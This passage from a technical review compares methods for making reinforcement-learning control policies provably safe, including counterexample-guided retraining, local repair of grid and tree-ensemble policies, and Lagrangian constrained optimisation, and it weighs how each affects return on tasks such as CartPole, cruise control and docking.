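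Training has to start from a state before the failure, because starting at the failure itself would be too late. For CartPole, the method goes back 10 steps, so training on a counterexample usually starts partway through an episode, close to the mistake. For MountainCarContinuous, it goes back all 200 steps, to the initial states. The method also trains on ordinary episodes to prevent forgetting. The training mixture used by So and colleagues also includes some ordinary starts.

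The control runs the same loop, with the same verifier and rule for accepting policies, but starts every episode in an ordinary initial state. Any systematic difference between the two methods must therefore come from starting episodes from counterexamples. The acceptance rule does not depend on return.

| Task | Measure | Before | VESPA | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Steps proven safe (mean) | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
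| CartPole | Mean return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous | Runs proven safe from every start | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous | Mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

### Why did the CartPole policies lose return?

The CartPole experiment had 48 runs per method. With the counterexample starts, VESPA proved as many steps safe after two rounds as the control did after ten. Among pairs of runs with the same original policy and random seed, VESPA was ahead in 26 after three rounds and behind in five.

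No run proved safety for all 200 steps. The verifier splits the reachable set into more and more pieces until they no longer fit in memory. If this happens beyond the depth the current policy has already reached, the run ends and the depth so far counts as a lower bound on the number of safe steps. Running out of memory ended 40 of the 48 VESPA runs and 26 of the 48 control runs. The true number of safe steps may therefore be higher than the table shows, and the final gap between the methods is uncertain.

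Some runs lost much more return than others. The median return after VESPA was 492, so half of the runs kept nearly all of their return. The mean was only 423, so the other half must have averaged about 355 at most.

König and colleagues suspect that a difference in episode length caused the loss. Retraining episodes end at step 200, but the reported return counts up to 500 steps. Suppose a cart drifts steadily and is 2 m from the centre of the track after 200 steps. It hasn't failed, so it earns the maximum return in retraining. But the track ends 2.4 m from the centre, so in a 500-step episode the cart runs off the track at step 240 and scores 240 points instead of 500.

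This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the control has the same 200-step limit and 100-point penalty for failure, yet it lost only 19 points, compared with 73 for VESPA. The limit may still affect VESPA more strongly, since an episode that begins at step 54 has only 146 steps left, which gives the policy even less reason to plan ahead.

The loss isn't simply the price of deeper proofs, either. The table shows averages after different numbers of retraining rounds.

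| Rounds | VESPA: extra steps proven | VESPA: return | VESPA: runs out of memory | Control: extra steps proven | Control: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 459 | 17 | 6.9 | 487 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 445 | 26 | 10.7 | 473 |
| 4 | 24.7 | 439 | 34 | 14.3 | 462 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 423 | 40 | 21.3 | 477 |

After two rounds, VESPA had added 21.3 proven steps and its mean return was 445. The control took ten rounds to add the same number, but its return was then 477. Part of this difference in return may come from the stopping rule. The control's return fell to 462 after four rounds and later recovered, but most VESPA runs had ended by then, so their returns could not recover.

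False alarms are another possible cause. König and colleagues examined 21 cases in which the verifier had reported a first violation in CartPole. When they divided the responsible initial states into 16 smaller boxes, the verifier could prove all the boxes safe beyond that step in 16 cases, so the original alarms at that step were false. Retraining on a false alarm teaches the policy to recover from states it may never visit, which can lower return without preventing any failure. König and colleagues conclude that false alarms don't impair retraining because the counterexamples clearly increase the number of proven steps, but that number measures safety rather than return.

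In CartPole, an episode scores fewer than 500 points only if it fails early, so a mean return of 423 implies that at least 15% of the test episodes ended in failure. The formal requirement covers only the first 200 steps, so a failure at step 240 doesn't violate it. But anyone who wanted the pole to stay up for 500 steps would consider many of these policies worse than before. If some policy can balance the pole from every start, none of the lost return was necessary for safety.

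An obvious remedy is to make performance part of the stopping rule, as an earlier method does in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021). The method defines safety as never choosing certain actions in certain states, and computes the exact regions of states where the network chooses a forbidden action. It then starts a training episode at each corner of these regions and penalises every forbidden action, usually with the lowest reward in the policy's past experience. The loop ends only when no unsafe region remains and the network's performance meets a preset threshold relative to the original. The method therefore cannot return a safe policy that performs too poorly, but the loop may never end.

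### Why did the MountainCar policies gain return?

In MountainCarContinuous, by contrast, the mean return rose from 84 to 92 after at most five rounds of VESPA. The requirement was to reach the goal within 200 steps, and the verifier could initially prove this for an average of only 55.7% of the start regions. By the end, VESPA had produced a policy that was proven safe from every start in 53 of 60 runs.

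The control's return also rose to 92, so the counterexample starts don't explain the increase. A better explanation is that the original policies had more room for improvement than the CartPole policies. König and colleagues had trained them for 1 million steps, compared with 50 million for CartPole, and accepted any policy that reached the goal in time in at least 10% of episodes. For CartPole, they had picked the version of each policy with the highest return, which was already 496 out of 500 and could hardly improve.

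In MountainCarContinuous too, making more starts safe should tend to raise the mean return, because the reward favours reaching the goal quickly. But after one round, the mean return had dipped to 80 with VESPA and 82 with the control before it later improved, even though far more starts were already safe.

Starting from counterexamples had a modest benefit. It led to seven more fully safe policies than the control, and in the 42 pairs where both methods succeeded, VESPA needed an average of 2.2 rounds and the control needed 2.7. The 60 runs started from only six distinct policies, so they are not 60 independent results. Half of the ordinary starts failed at first, so ordinary training also encountered many counterexamples. A larger advantage would be more likely if failures were rare, but this experiment didn't test that.

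### Does training only on counterexamples work?

Earlier work shows why VESPA includes ordinary episodes. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) uses a falsifier to search for counterexamples. After each simulated episode, a statistical model estimates how safe the untested starts are, and the falsifier next runs the one with the greatest expected improvement on the worst violation so far. The search also varies settings such as the length of the CartPole pole.

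The repair has two stages. The first trains a separate helper policy on the failing trajectories alone, with a reward that penalizes violations, so that it learns to recover from dangerous situations. The second adjusts the original policy to make it more likely to take the helper's corrected actions on those trajectories. This adjustment uses PPO's clipping rule, which stops raising an action's probability once the original policy gives it 20% more probability than the helper does. The aim is to change the original policy only near the failures.

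The table shows how many counterexamples the search found in 200 tests. The figures before repair are averages over 20 searches.

| Task | Before repair | New policy with a safety penalty | Helper policy | New policy with ordinary and counterexample episodes | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 174 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 or 0 |
| BipedalWalker | 41 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
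| LunarLander | 41 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

For Pendulum, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta list 89 failures for the repaired policy in their table, but write that the search found no failures in any repaired policy. The 89 may be a copying error, since the same number appears for the new policy with a safety penalty.

The helper policy was worse than the original in two of the four tasks. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to cross uneven ground, it failed 145 of 200 tests, compared with about 41 for the original. The helper was trained only on emergencies, and Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta explain that it hadn't kept the original's good behaviour and so failed in new places.

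Training a new policy on both kinds of episode worked well in CartPole and Pendulum but left 41 failures in BipedalWalker. It also took about two to four times as many simulation steps as training the helper and adjusting the original policy, not counting the original policy's training.

The evidence about return is weaker. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta state that repaired policies don't differ significantly from the originals in reward, but they don't report returns before and after repair. Instead, they measure the distance between the states the two policies visit. The average distance was 1.3 in CartPole and 11.2 in BipedalWalker, but these values depend on the number of state variables and their units, so they are a poor measure of how much reward changed.

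An unchanged average return is plausible for Pendulum and LunarLander even without that measurement. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021) also reports tests from random starts. Only about 1% of these failed in the two tasks, so removing all the failures would barely change the average if returns from the other starts stayed the same. In CartPole, however, 62% of random tests failed, partly because the search also varied the pole and the motor strength. A repair that changes the outcome of most episodes could easily change the average return too.

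Some of the safety requirements are limits on return. In Pendulum, an episode counts as a failure if its total reward falls below −300, so removing a counterexample raises the return from that start by definition. In LunarLander, by contrast, some landings earned more than 200 points but counted as failures because the craft came down too far from the flags. Correcting these landings may raise or lower the return, depending on how much reward the landing position is worth.

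### What happens when repair includes demonstrations?

Starting an episode near a failure lets the policy practise there but doesn't show it how to succeed. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, 2024) also supply demonstrations, which are recorded examples of success. Their main task is the video game Super Mario Bros., in which the agent sees the screen, earns reward for getting further through a level, and loses some reward when it dies.

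A search program first finds one route through the level by trying actions and backing up whenever Mario dies. Each test puts the agent in one of the places where the search had to back up and lets it play for a fixed number of steps, with 1% of its actions chosen at random. The researchers also create varied demonstrations by repeatedly altering the successful route and keeping the versions that score well and explore new states.

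To repair a policy, Tappler and colleagues select demonstrations that pass near the failed tests and train the policy on a mixture of these and its own experience. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to half so that the training data doesn't change abruptly. The control continues ordinary training for another 15,000 episodes, the same number used for two rounds of repair and creating the demonstrations combined. They ran each method five times.

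In Level 3, which is full of pits, the original policy was poor. After one repair, it passed almost every test but still earned little reward, because Mario now died at a point that no test covered. The researchers noticed episodes ending there and added demonstrations from nearby. A second repair raised the return above that of agents given demonstrations from the beginning of training, and test failures stayed low. Additional ordinary training improved neither safety nor return.

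Low return revealed a failure that the safety tests had missed. This can happen in tasks where failure cuts off future reward, such as Super Mario Bros. and CartPole. In the braking example with no crash cost, return does not reveal crashes, because cars that hit the wall travel at least as far as those that stop.

In Level 4, the original policy already earned a high return. After the first repair, the policy passed most of the tests it had failed before but began to fail others, so it became less safe overall and its return became unstable. Kresse and colleagues warn of this danger in retraining. The second repair fixed most of these problems, and only one test still failed, in three of the five runs. Since the original policy had little reward left to gain, the repair improved safety but not return. Ordinary training sometimes made this policy less safe, even though the reward included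 a penalty for dying.

Tappler and colleagues show the returns as training curves and don't give averages for the finished policies, so the size of the gain in Level 3 is hard to compare with the results for VESPA. The comparison with ordinary training also doesn't isolate the effect of counterexamples, because the repaired policy was trained on both difficult situations and demonstrations of how to get through them.

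They also repaired an agent that had to cross three rooms while avoiding lava. In the text, they report that the share of failed tests fell from 16% to 0.62%, but the accompanying chart goes up to only 3%, so the starting value may have been 1.6%. The repaired agent stayed further from the lava and reached the goal in fewer steps. Ordinary training had struggled with this maze because the agent gets little reward before the goal, so the original policy again had a lot of room to improve.

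## Do smaller changes to the policy preserve its return?

Retraining a neural network policy can introduce new failures. Most of the network's weights affect the action in most states, so a gradient step that corrects one decision also shifts many others. Local repair is meant to avoid this by changing the policy's action only in chosen parts of the state space.

A local repair cannot assign different actions to states that the policy does not distinguish. Suppose the car's policy is a table with a separate entry for every speed and every 5 m of gap, initially matching the 20 m threshold. All the fatal decisions then fall under one entry, for gaps between 20 and 25 m at 10 m/s. Changing this entry from rolling on to braking makes every start safe and gives a mean return of 30, the same as a threshold of 25 m. If each entry covers 10 m instead, the fatal decisions share an entry with harmless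 ones between 25 and 30 m. Changing that entry makes every car brake after one second and gives a mean return of 25.

### Finding the decision to change

Kresse and colleagues call their repair method ReachECO, after the "engineering change orders" that chip designers use to patch a finished circuit. It works on grid-based policies, which take one fixed action in each cell, and has five steps.

1. Starting from all initial states, compute boxes that are certain to contain every state the policy can reach, one time step at a time. Stop when some box may lead to an unsafe state.
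2. Look for another action that keeps every state in that box safe. If there is none, go back to the box one time step earlier and look for an action there.
3. Keep going back until some action allows a safe continuation, at least up to the time of the original violation. States from one box can spread over several cells by the next time step, and each of those cells needs a safe action too.
4. Combine the new repair with all earlier ones by choosing a single action for every cell.
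5. Patch the cells whose action has changed, and resume step 1 from the earliest time step that the patch affects.

For the car with a 20 m threshold, the forward computation finds the first unavoidable violation among cars that have been driving for three seconds. The method then goes back twice.

| Time | Cars that will crash | Can another action save them? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | gap under 5 m, speed 5 m/s | no |
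| 2 s | gap 10–15 m, speed 10 m/s | no |
| 1 s | gap 20–25 m, speed 10 m/s | yes, braking |

After the method records the groups in the first two rows as infeasible, it needs to go back only one step when another trajectory is about to enter one of them. Kresse and colleagues found that some repairs in the larger version of their cruise-control task required searching 11 or more steps ahead, which was too many with 11 possible actions. They made the search manageable by allowing only full braking.

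In step 4, a constraint solver looks for an assignment that satisfies every repair and stays as close as possible to the original outputs. If the repairs conflict, the method goes further back in time for some of them. Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard even in simple finite games, so the solver stops optimising after 60 seconds and uses the best assignment it has found.

The patched policy is

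$$\pi'(s) = \pi(s) + \sum_{q} g_q(s)\,\Delta_q,$$

where the sum covers the repaired cells, $g_q(s)$ is 1 if $s$ lies in cell $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells, the output is exactly the same as before. A patch therefore resembles a shield, except that it is a fixed part of the policy.

A patch can change the consequences of decisions it leaves unchanged. A car that now brakes at 24 m reaches the 14 m mark at 5 m/s instead of 10 m/s, so the policy's decision in that state starts to matter. The method therefore has to verify the policy again after every patch.

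### What do the guarantees assume?

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO. The first, soundness, is that any policy it returns as certified is safe from every initial state, either up to the time limit or forever. This assumes the computed boxes contain every state the system can reach, including states between decisions. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal.

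The second theorem is that the method always terminates. It assumes a finite number of cells, actions and time steps, and a solver that always finds a joint assignment if there is one. Each repair imposes a requirement that the current policy violates, and a finite grid with finitely many actions allows only finitely many policies. The method drops an old requirement only when it conflicts with one that applies at the initial time step. It never drops requirements that apply at that step, so it can't repeat the same cycle of repairs forever.

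Termination alone is a weak guarantee, because the method may end by returning "unknown". The third theorem, completeness, guarantees that ReachECO returns a certified policy if some policy on the same grid would pass all of the verifier's checks and the search tries every action. Kresse and colleagues admit that trying every action is "largely aspirational", so they add a version of the theorem in which the search only has to include the actions of one policy that would pass.

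None of the three theorems concerns return. The method protects return only through the solver's bias toward small changes, and experiments are needed to test whether that is enough.

### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five policies for cruise control, where the task is to avoid hitting a slower car ahead. They built the policies from small Boolean lookup tables, which can be trained by gradient descent, but the policies still take a fixed action in each cell. In all five cases, ReachECO produced a policy with a proof of permanent safety.

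They compared it with several alternatives. Two fine-tuned the policy on failing states, with full braking as the correct action, and on 100,000 safe examples of the original behaviour. REASSURE, an existing repair method for neural networks, adds small networks that are active only around the faulty regions. STLGym continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on how well the policy satisfies the safety requirement.

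| Method | Policy type | Exact infeasible region given | Certified safe | States with a changed action | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | lookup tables | yes | yes | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning | lookup tables | yes | yes | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning | neural network | yes | yes | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE | neural network | yes | could not be checked | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO | lookup tables | no | yes | 12.6% | 0.057 |
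| STLGym | neural network | no | no | 41.4% | 0.151 |

A state counts as changed if the policy's output, which ranges from −1 to 1, differs by more than a millionth. This threshold favours local repair, because fine-tuning slightly changes almost every output. The last column gives the average change over all states, where ReachECO ties with the fine-tuned neural network. ReachECO's local repair made fewer but larger changes. Dividing the average change by the share of states changed gives about 0.44 per affected output for ReachECO, compared with 0.08 for the fine-tuned network.

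The neural networks also had a different starting point. The one that REASSURE repaired collided in 12.7% of test episodes, while the lookup-table policies averaged about 25%, so it needed less repair. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which have the same type of policy and the same information. In that comparison, fine-tuning changed nearly every state and its mean change was nine times as large, despite the 100,000 examples meant to preserve the old behaviour.

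The mean return of the five policies rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair with ReachECO. The reward gives up to 10 points per step for gentle control and subtracts 2,000 for a collision, so removing collisions should raise the return a lot. The higher mean therefore doesn't show whether the repair lowered the return in episodes that were already safe.

The published figures allow a rough answer. The policy with the most collisions crashed in 33.4% of test episodes and had a mean return of 1,957. An episode with a collision scores at least −2,000, so the other episodes can have averaged at most

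$$\frac{1957 + 0.334 \times 2000}{0.666} \approx 3942.$$

After repair, this policy never crashed in 1,000 test episodes, and its return averaged 3,916 across all of them. For each of the five policies, the average return after repair is within 1% of the highest average that its collision-free episodes could have had before. The comparison is imperfect because the new average includes starts that used to end in a crash. But it suggests that the repair barely affected the episodes that were already going well, as local repair is meant to do.

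These returns come from the runs that received the exact infeasible region. Kresse and colleagues report no returns for the runs without that region, in which ReachECO changed 50% more states, or for the two kinds of fine-tuned policy that reached a certificate. The experiment therefore shows that a small change preserved return here, but not that the larger changes would have reduced it.

Kresse and colleagues show returns for STLGym, which fell substantially in some of the five runs. They also tested each policy at ten points during training, and every version still collided from some starts near the edge of the feasible region. However, the fine-tuning reward was the smallest gap to the car ahead so far in the episode, with no term for gentle control. A policy that trains on a different reward can easily lose some of the original one, so the lower returns are better evidence about the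 choice of reward than about the size of the change.

### Docking and steering

The other two tasks have four state variables instead of two. In Docking2D, a spacecraft approaches a docking point and must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Certifying a policy all the way to the dock means covering more than 850 time steps. In a 2025 verification competition, no entrant could certify all of a smaller starting region, even for 40 steps.

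ReachECO certified all three policies in this task, taking 15 to 65 minutes for each. One needed no changes. Another had never failed in testing but needed changes in five cells, and its mean return stayed at 3.066. The third had failed in about 24% of tests from the starting region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total, and its return rose from 3.003 to 3.060.

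Kresse and colleagues also estimated the size of a patch that corrects every cell from which the spacecraft could break the speed limit, whether or not the policy gets there. It would have needed at least 87,000 extra circuit elements for each policy, compared with at most 6,400 for ReachECO. ReachECO's patches are smaller in large part because it ignores states that the policy can't reach.

In Car2D, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original policy had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the policy then passed. Test runs almost never entered some of these cells, so the repair may have corrected rare failures or responded to false alarms.

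A false alarm probably does less harm here than in VESPA's retraining, because a patch alters only the cells involved. If the policy rarely visits those cells, the average return can barely change. Kresse and colleagues don't report returns for Car2D, so this is an inference rather than a measured result.

### Faults in tree-ensemble policies

Cascioli and colleagues repair a different kind of policy, an ensemble of 20 decision trees. Each leaf of a tree holds a score for every action. The current state reaches one leaf in each tree, and the policy adds up each action's scores from those leaves and takes the action with the highest total.

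In these tasks, an action can have several possible outcomes. For example, a truck on an icy road may fail to slow down. A fault, the fatal decision on an unsafe run, is therefore an action that the policy takes in a feasible state and that can lead to an infeasible state.

Their repair loop first searches for unsafe runs by random testing biased towards bad outcomes. It then locates the faults in these runs, changes the policy so that it no longer makes any of the faulty decisions found so far, and tests again. When testing finds no new faults, a verifier checks whether any unsafe runs remain. The first two steps come from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues), and the default verifier comes from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues).

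Locating a fault means deciding which states on the run are feasible, and this can be slow. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, show that the best earlier algorithm can take exponentially long, because it may explore a state once for every path that leads to it. In their example, a problem with 42 states has about a million such paths. Their algorithm starts from a candidate policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes the policy's decisions as it finds infeasible states. Every unsuccessful round identifies at least one more infeasible state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states. The new algorithm was about as fast as the old one on existing benchmarks and exponentially faster on a task modelled on the game Flappy Bird. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of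 state variables.

### Changing as few leaf values as possible

To correct the faults, Cascioli and colleagues leave the shape of the trees alone and change only the scores in the leaves. Write $v_{l,a}$ for the score of action $a$ in leaf $l$, and $L(s)$ for the leaves that state $s$ reaches, one per tree. The new scores $v'$ solve

$$\min_{v'} \sum_{l,a} |v'_{l,a} - v_{l,a}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{l \in L(s_i)} v'_{l,a_i} < \max_{a \neq a_i} \sum_{l \in L(s_i)} v'_{l,a}$$

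for every known fault, where $s_i$ is the state and $a_i$ the faulty action. At each fault, some other action must now have a higher total. Because of the maximum, this is an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each action that could overtake the faulty one.

The smallest change to a policy's scores is not necessarily the smallest change to its behaviour. Suppose the car's policy has two trees, and at a gap of 24 m their combined scores are 5 for rolling on and 3 for braking. The smallest repair changes the scores by slightly more than 2 in total. It could change the first tree, where the leaf for this state covers all gaps from 20 to 30 m, or the second, where the leaf covers all gaps from 22 to 26 m. Both options have the same objective value in the integer program, but the first may make many more cars brake early.

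The constraints also require only that the action change, so the new action may be a fault too. If it is, the loop has to find it in a later round and rule it out. Sometimes the program has no solution, for instance when two states reach the same leaves in every tree but need different actions. The method then adds a tree that separates the conflicting states, with all its scores at zero, and tries again.

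Cascioli and colleagues prove that the whole loop ends with a safe policy if the state space is finite and every initial state is feasible. The theorem doesn't cover continuous state spaces, and its proof assumes unlimited time and memory, random testing that could produce any run, and complete fault analysis and verification. The loop ends because a finite state space contains only finitely many faults and the loop retains each one it finds. If an initial state is infeasible, the verifier might keep returning the same unsafe run, which contains no fault to correct.

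### Did the tree policies still reach their goals?

Cascioli and colleagues measured safety on 10,000 initial states that the repair had not used, except in tasks with too few states for this. They compared the repair with a much more local one that used the same list of faults. For each fault, the local repair added a "penalty tree" that lowers the score of the faulty action in that exact state and changes nothing else. The table shows percentages for six of the tasks.

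| Task | Faults | Unsafe starts: before | Leaf repair | Penalty trees | Goal reached: before | Leaf repair | Penalty trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, version 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 92.8 |
| Blocksworld, version 2 | 15 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | 92.7 |
| Aircraft logistics | 2,574 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Long one-way road | 11,349 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 4.7 |
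| Icy two-way road | 989 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Following a car | 2,224 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 77.6 |

Leaf repair made the policies much safer. The share of unsafe starts fell wherever the loop produced a repaired policy, except in an icy-road task where no policy can be safe. Of the 21 task instances in the main results, six ended with a policy that a verifier proved safe, and nine of the full set of 47 did. In most other cases, the verifier ran out of time or memory. Schubert and Höller's newer verifier, from *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, could reduce the number of such cases, since it verified more tree policies in less time than the loop's default verifier.

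Penalty trees show that a repair can be too local. In the car-following task, correcting 2,224 individual states prevented no failures from new starts, because the policy almost never returns to exactly the same state in a continuous state space. Leaf repair corrected the same states and removed every observed failure, because each correction also applied to nearby states in the same leaf.

Blocksworld shows the opposite risk. The policy has to rearrange stacks of blocks without putting too many on the table. In the first version, a single fault caused all the unsafe starts. The penalty tree corrected it without any loss, while leaf repair lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. Cascioli and colleagues report that the repaired policies started to move in cycles. Both methods corrected the same decision, so the loss must come from the other decisions that leaf repair changed.

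They describe Blocksworld as the only exception to their finding that safety does not reduce goal-reaching, but success also fell on the icy two-way road, from 17.2 to 13.8%. Without the verifier, the loop stopped earlier with a success rate of 20.4%, but 29.3% of starts were still unsafe. Removing these last unsafe starts therefore lowered success by 6.6 percentage points. Safety itself may require this drop, or it may be a side effect of the repair. In a slightly larger version of the same task, the last rounds removed even more unsafe starts, and success rose by a percentage point.

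The claim that repair didn't hurt performance is also weaker than it looks, because in three of the 21 instances neither the original policy nor the repaired one ever reached the goal. Many of the gains also have a simple explanation. In the car-following task, every episode that didn't crash reached the goal, so the success rate rose by exactly as much as the crash rate fell. The success rate also ignores how long a policy takes, which a return with discounting or a per-step penalty would include.

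### What local repair needs

Both methods depend on a model of the environment. ReachECO needs equations of motion and reliable bounds on every state between two decisions, and Kresse and colleagues derived these bounds separately for each task. Changing leaf scores doesn't require a model, but finding the faults and verifying the result require one. If the model is wrong, the repair may correct the wrong decisions, and the proof may not hold for the real system.

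The policy also has to allow local changes. Grids and trees do, but someone who has already trained a neural network would first have to convert it, as Cascioli and colleagues did by training trees to imitate neural policies. Conversion can lower return before any repair begins. In Docking2D, the three repaired policies earned 1 to 3% less return than the neural policy from the verification competition, although nobody has certified that neural policy as safe. REASSURE can patch a neural network directly, and it changed fewer states than any other method in the cruise-control comparison. But the verifier in that experiment didn't support the patched network, so the result couldn't be certified.

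The number of state variables is the hardest limit. The docking policies divide each of their four variables into 162 intervals, which makes about 700 million cells. Eight variables would make about $5 \times 10^{17}$. ReachECO examines only the cells that the policy may reach, but the boxes and possible continuations still multiply as the number of variables grows. Its three test tasks have at most four variables each, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important challenge for future work.

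## How does repair compare with constrained optimisation during training?

Repair starts from an already trained policy. The main alternative, constrained optimisation, builds a safety limit into training. These methods learn from ordinary episodes and need no verifier, so they can handle systems with far more state variables than local repair can. However, the usual version limits only the average amount of unsafe behaviour.

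### A budget for the average cost

Constrained optimisation assigns a cost to unsafe events and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost of an episode and $d$ is the limit. The most common approach turns the limit into a price. With a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

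One full step of the method works as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update two critics. One predicts the remaining return from a state, and the other predicts the remaining cost.
3. Change the policy to increase $L$, so that it favours actions whose gain in return exceeds $\lambda$ times their extra cost.
4. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

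In the braking example, let each crash have a cost of 1 and let the limit be $d = 0.05$, or 5% crashes. For thresholds between 15 and 25 m, the mean distance is $55 - \theta$ and the crash rate is $(25 - \theta)/10$. Each extra metre of threshold loses one unit of return and saves $\lambda/10$ in penalties. Suppose training has reached $\theta = 20$ and $\lambda = 5$. Step 3 lowers the threshold slightly, because an extra metre would lose more return than it saves in penalties. The crash rate is about 45 percentage points over the limit, so with $\alpha = 10$, step 4 raises $\lambda$ to about 9.5. The next update raises $\lambda$ above 10, and the threshold starts to rise.

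The multiplier $\lambda$ keeps growing until the crash rate is down to 5%, and by then it has far overshot the threshold of 10. After that it can fall by at most 0.5 per step, because the crash rate can't be more than 5 points below the limit. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say this delay causes a well-known problem in which training swings between too many violations and too much caution. One remedy is to use a PID controller, taken from engineering, which also reacts to the size and trend of the violation, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues say it often does no better than the plain update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises the PID approach with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

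PPO-Lagrangian, from 2019, is this method with PPO as the learning algorithm. An older approach has no multiplier to tune. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, linearise the constraint around the current policy and look for the best new policy within a small distance $\delta$ that satisfies it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes this method, CPO, as bounding the worst-case violation at each update. The bound is

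$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any single state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is only 0.01, the bound allows a cost of 14 above the limit, so it gives little assurance in long tasks.

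### What does a limit on the average allow?

Suppose training finds the best policy for the braking example with at most 5% crashes. That policy has a threshold of 24.5 m. Its cars travel 30.5 m on average, compared with 30 m for the safe policy, and every car that starts strictly between 34.5 and 35 m still crashes. These crashes remain because each one adds 10 m of travel and the limit allows them. A more flexible policy could crash from any 5% of starts, and the best one would crash from those where avoiding a crash lowers return the most.

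Standard benchmarks make similar allowances. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Safety Gymnasium, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, is designed around expected-cost budgets, with a limit of 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy can average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still satisfy the constraint. *SteinGate* (2026) therefore also reports the share of episodes that stay within the budget, and the return of those episodes alone. These figures are more informative than a mean, although an episode within the budget may still contain unsafe steps.

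Within an episode, several steps below the cost threshold can also offset one very dangerous step, as Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. They count only the excess above the threshold at each step. For problems with $S$ states, they prove that the total excess during $T$ steps of training grows roughly as $\sqrt{ST}$, apart from a term that doesn't depend on $T$, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof assumes a finite set of states and a feasible initial state.

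Setting $d = 0$ removes the allowance in principle. The multiplier can then never fall, because the cost is never negative and so can't be below $d$. In the braking example, any multiplier above 10 leads to a threshold of 25 m, the best safe value.

In practice, $J_C$ is estimated from sampled episodes. For the CartPole policy with 12 failures in 100 million starts, even a million training episodes would have only an 11% chance of including a failure. Without one, the estimated cost is zero, so a stricter limit has no effect.

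### A multiplier for every state

State-wise methods replace the single budget with a limit for each state. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, train a network that gives each state its own multiplier. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,v(s) - \lambda(s)\,(v_C(s) - d)\,\big],$$

where $v(s)$ and $v_C(s)$ are the expected return and cost from state $s$. In the braking example, multipliers would grow for starts between 30 and 35 m and stay at zero for the others.

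The multiplier for an infeasible initial state grows without limit, as it would in repair. Ma, Guan and colleagues argue that continuing to optimise such states damages performance, and they define their constraint only for feasible ones. They also classify a state as infeasible when its multiplier exceeds a cutoff, which they set at 2. This idea is useful for repair too. But their training objective still averages over all sampled states, including infeasible ones with huge multipliers, so their method doesn't fully avoid the damage to performance.

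The tests used two navigation tasks in which a robot collects bonuses and avoids obstacles. The limit on unsafe actions was 10%, and an episode that exceeded it counted as dangerous. TRPO-Lagrangian is the multiplier method with an older learning algorithm.

| Task | Measure | Feasible Actor-Critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Unsafe actions | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
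| Point-Button | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Point-Button | Return | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Car-Goal | Unsafe actions | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
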